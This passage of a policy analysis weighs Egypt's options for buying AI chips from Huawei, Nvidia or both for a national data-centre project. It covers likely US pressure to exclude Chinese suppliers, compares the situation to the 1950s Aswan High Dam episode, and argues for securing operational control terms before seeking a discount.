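Egypt could also try to buy from both Huawei and Nvidia, as Brazil plans to, with one company supplying the training cloud and the other the inference clusters. Their chips would work badly together on one training job, but engineers could copy finished models from one system to the other. Maintaining a second set of spare parts and specialists would be a fairly heavy burden for a project of this size.

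The US government might not allow such a split. In a 2025 commentary on the US–China AI race, Chatham House, a London think tank, described American officials and companies as trying to force other countries to choose between American and Chinese technology. Humain, the Saudi AI company, had to promise not to buy Huawei equipment. Chilukuri and Scanlon propose that countries seeking a strategic technology partnership with the United States give up China-linked digital infrastructure. Egypt could have to replace much of its phone network to get a few hundred chips if that condition were applied strictly. Chilukuri and Scanlon also list Egypt among the security partners where China must not dominate, but they say that trying to stop Chinese technology everywhere would fail, even in those countries.

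Egypt faced a similar situation in the 1950s. The United States and Britain offered in 1955 to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, but the US withdrew its offer in July 1956, after Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc and recognised the People's Republic of China. Egypt got its dam, but only by losing US support and relying on the Soviet Union, which later financed it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was celebrating the 70th anniversary of Egypt's recognition when it announced Xi's visit in August.

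The stakes are much lower than they were with the dam, and a data centre project is easier to divide between suppliers. If American officials insisted on excluding Huawei, they might accept a promise that covered only the buildings with Nvidia chips. They could instead demand that the Egyptian state buy no Ascend chips at all, and Egypt would then have to give up Huawei's offer before it knew whether the American one would get a licence. Egypt would be safer asking for the licence conditions in writing while Huawei's offer was still open.

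Egypt should probably use its leverage to secure control over the system before seeking a lower price. A 20% discount on a $60 million system would save $12 million once. Before signing, the supplier could easily agree to let Egypt hold the keys, give Egyptian operators full access and allow Egypt to export every record. Those terms would be much harder to obtain two years later, when ministries relied on the system and the other bidder had gone.
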